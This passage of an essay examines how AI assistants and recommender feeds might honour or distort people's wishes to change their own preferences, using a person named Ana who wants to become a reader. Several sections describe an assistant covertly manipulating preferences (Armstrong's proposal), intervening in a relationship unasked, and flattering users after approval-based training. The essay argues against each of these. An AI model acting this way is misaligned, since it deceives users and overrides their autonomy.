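Readers raised hard cases for Ammann's criterion. An antidepressant can change what someone cares about by acting directly on the brain, and few people would object if the patient takes it willingly, though willingness isn't enough if the patient doesn't know about a serious side effect. Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. If a person wants the change now and would still want it after learning more, perhaps it is acceptable even though they can't turn back. Ammann saw the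 appeal of this but was wary of relying on what an idealised self would accept, since there may be several such selves and we don't know what they would accept. She acknowledged that her criterion would sometimes prevent good changes, but thought giving it up would risk allowing much worse ones.

A smoker who wants to lose the craving may ask a doctor not to let them abandon the attempt to quit in the second week, when withdrawal is hard. Restricting their ability to back out may then serve their wish, provided that they agreed to the restriction while calm and that it ends on a fixed date.

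*Recognising the importance of preference change* calls people's own views about how their preferences change "preference-change preferences". Ana may have a meta-preference for loving books but also want to get there without hypnosis, so hypnotising her would satisfy only the meta-preference. The paper gives reasons for people to reject methods that are manipulative or that serve somebody else's interests. Hidden methods are especially objectionable because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want.

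It also argues that nobody can define someone's best interests without consulting their meta-preferences. This applies even to definitions like Railton's, because some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional, and a calm observer has no neutral grounds for overruling them. But a footnote adds that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference, so an app shouldn't take away an hour of videos that Ana badly needs just because she made one wistful remark.

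### When the parts of a person disagree

So far we have assumed that Ana can give permission as a single person. On the conflict reading, she has competing preferences, and her permission to suppress the others may come from the one that favours books. *The self-unalignment problem*, by Jan Kulveit and a co-author, describes a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, with some procedure for turning those goals into action.

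An assistant can do serious harm by doing exactly what you ask. Suppose you ask it to make you more productive at work. Your friends, family, sport and art also take up your attention, so it could make you more productive by getting you to stop caring about them, even though they are most of what you value.

An assistant that serves the parts directly can be just as bad. Suppose you ask it to choose a holiday for you and your partner. It simulates years of your inner dialogue, concludes that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone, and books a horrible holiday to cause the break-up it thinks you want. It may be right about your fear, but you didn't ask it to intervene in your relationship.

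Adding meta-preferences doesn't necessarily resolve such conflicts. Kulveit and his co-author argue that it may only move them up a level, because a person can have several stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences. Ana could come to love books and be glad that she does, or she could enjoy her videos and no longer feel that she ought to read. In either case she would feel no pressure to switch to the other, so an assistant that only tried to make her consistent could choose whichever was easier to produce.

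One reader concluded that people value arguing about values, so an AI should leave decisions about values to people even if it could make them well. In Ana's case, for example, an assistant can point out that what she says at breakfast conflicts with what she does at night, but if it resolves the conflict for her, she loses the chance to decide what kind of person to be.

### Setting limits on influence

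It would be impractical to ban all influence, since any system that people use every day will affect their tastes. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD on these grounds, arguing that it would often recommend doing nothing. They propose instead that a system should try to improve people's lives within five limits:

- It should not increase conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
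- The person should endorse what happened when looking back on it.
- It should not change the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make them more mistaken about facts that affect their preferences.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

None of these would be enough alone. A feed that made Ana give up her wish would reduce her inner conflict, and she would later endorse the result. The limit on factual error is more useful because it would stop an app from winning her over to books by exaggerating their effect on her sleep.

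The limit on how far preferences change is the most direct attempt to prevent steering and the hardest to get right. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those expected under some baseline, such as no intervention. They cap both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time.

Suppose we measure Ana's taste by the share of evenings on which she would choose to read. It is 0.1 now and would stay there without help. If the maximum gap is 0.1, she can never get beyond 0.2, so the rule limits the size of the change and not just its speed. If we raise the maximum enough to let her reach 0.9, each month she stays there adds 0.8 to the sum of the gaps. She would then reach a cap of 10 on that sum after about a year, simply because the change she wanted has lasted.

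A different baseline can solve this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a good tutor would also have turned Ana into a reader, the gap is small and the help is allowed. They also say a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems like addiction, where leaving someone alone exposes them to harm. For a smoker who wants to be free of a craving, a sensible baseline might be what a good doctor would achieve. But whoever picks the baseline decides most of what counts as steering. Kanwal and Tran leave this choice open and say designers should make it explicitly.

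### Nudging people towards what they "really" want

Armstrong expected people to resist a machine's account of what they really want. He suggested that if the utility function his method produced seemed safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it".

A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that human preferences are inconsistent, and that the manipulation would compensate for a rebellious impulse that made the result unstable. The reader proposed letting people rebel at times and revise the utility function if they liked. People might learn that acting on whims didn't serve them well, but if they discovered the manipulation, they would trust the AI less and rebel more.

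The reader has the stronger argument. When Ana tells her app that she isn't a reader at heart, she may be annoyed with a machine, but she may also be right, and she is the app's best source for finding out. If the app first manipulates her into agreeing, her agreement is no longer evidence that it understood her. If she objects to covert influence, that objection is one of her preferences, so a utility function that left it out would misrepresent her preferences. Armstrong himself expected people's other preferences to prevent an AI from forcibly rewriting them, and it isn't clear why those preferences wouldn't also prevent subtle rewriting.

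His worry about instability still deserves an answer. Some people reject good advice because of where it comes from, and a smoker annoyed by an app's reminders to quit may smoke out of spite. An assistant could address this openly by offering its account as a guess and inviting the person to correct it.

### What AI companies ask of their assistants

People can now type wishes like Ana's into a general-purpose assistant, and the companies that build these assistants publish guidance on how they should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced one version, it said that models should empower users to make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and work to understand their goals and clarify uncertain details.

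Those two instructions support each other in Ana's case. An assistant that asked her what would be different if she preferred reading would clarify her goal and be less likely to push its own idea of it. The announcement also describes a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. But a ranking by role can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same user. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some.

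*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long statement of the values Anthropic hopes its model Claude will have. Joe Carlsmith, one of the lead authors, also argues that people needn't obey their idealised selves. According to Lawfare, the values Claude must weigh include individual wellbeing and people's autonomy and right to self-determination, in no particular order. Lawfare complains that this leaves Claude to work out the balance. For wishes about preferences, a fixed ranking might be worse. If autonomy always took priority, an assistant would have to ignore a smoker's stated wish whenever the smoker asked where to buy cigarettes. If wellbeing always did, the assistant could overrule Ana every evening.

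Whether it is good for Ana to rely on an assistant depends on what she meant by her wish. If she wants to know what is in the great novels, she can sensibly ask for summaries. If she wants to become a reader, the same summaries would replace the practice she needs, and she might regret them on reflection even if she found each one helpful.

Published guidance is evidence of what a company intends, but models may not always follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. Neither company's statement indicates how often this happens with wishes like Ana's, but Carroll and colleagues give a reason to expect some lapses. When people rate an assistant's answers, training can reward it for winning their approval by flattery or by hiding information. An assistant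 trained this way might tell Ana that her evenings are fine as they are, or that she is obviously a born reader, depending on which she seemed to want to hear.

Researchers could find out how often this happens by running the follow-up study suggested earlier for Blair and colleagues' system, with people who make the same wish for different reasons.

### Matching the help to the wish

On the outcome reading, a helper should secure the outcome and leave the person's tastes alone. Ana's friend can keep her phone in a drawer on the evenings she chooses, and a doctor can offer the smoker who fears for her lungs whatever reduces the risk most. Trying to change what they enjoy would go beyond what they asked for. Ana should still be able to end the restriction, since in the evening she may have reasons to use her phone that she overlooked at breakfast. Requiring a day's notice before unlocking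 the drawer would guard against passing temptation and still let her change her mind.

On the higher-order reading, a lock alone isn't enough, and the helper has to support a change of motive. The research behind *Recognising the importance of preference change* suggests some honest ways to do this. People tend to prefer activities that come easily to them, and new preferences often follow from new behaviour. So Ana might start with short, gripping books, read at an hour when she isn't exhausted, and join friends who talk about what they have read. She should know what each step is for and set the pace herself. It would also help if she and her friend agreed at the start on what would count as failure, such as dreading the evenings after ten books, because by then both may be reluctant to admit that the plan has failed.

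If Ana wants her preferences to reflect better information, the helper should supply the information and accept whatever she concludes. A friend who loves novels will be tempted to lend her only the best ones and not mention how many he has abandoned. A fair sample would include a book he found dull. She might then go back to her videos without guilt, and that would be a fair result.

On the conflict reading, she needs a compromise between her preferences, such as three evenings a week for books and the rest for whatever she likes, without trying to get rid of either one. If she was only making conversation, her friend can drop the subject.

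An app knows less about Ana than a friend does, and its owner has more to gain from one interpretation of what she said. It could still show Ana its guess at what she meant, ask before trying to change anything, and check with her every month whether to continue. Her old feed should stay one tap away, so that she keeps reading the new one only if she wants to.
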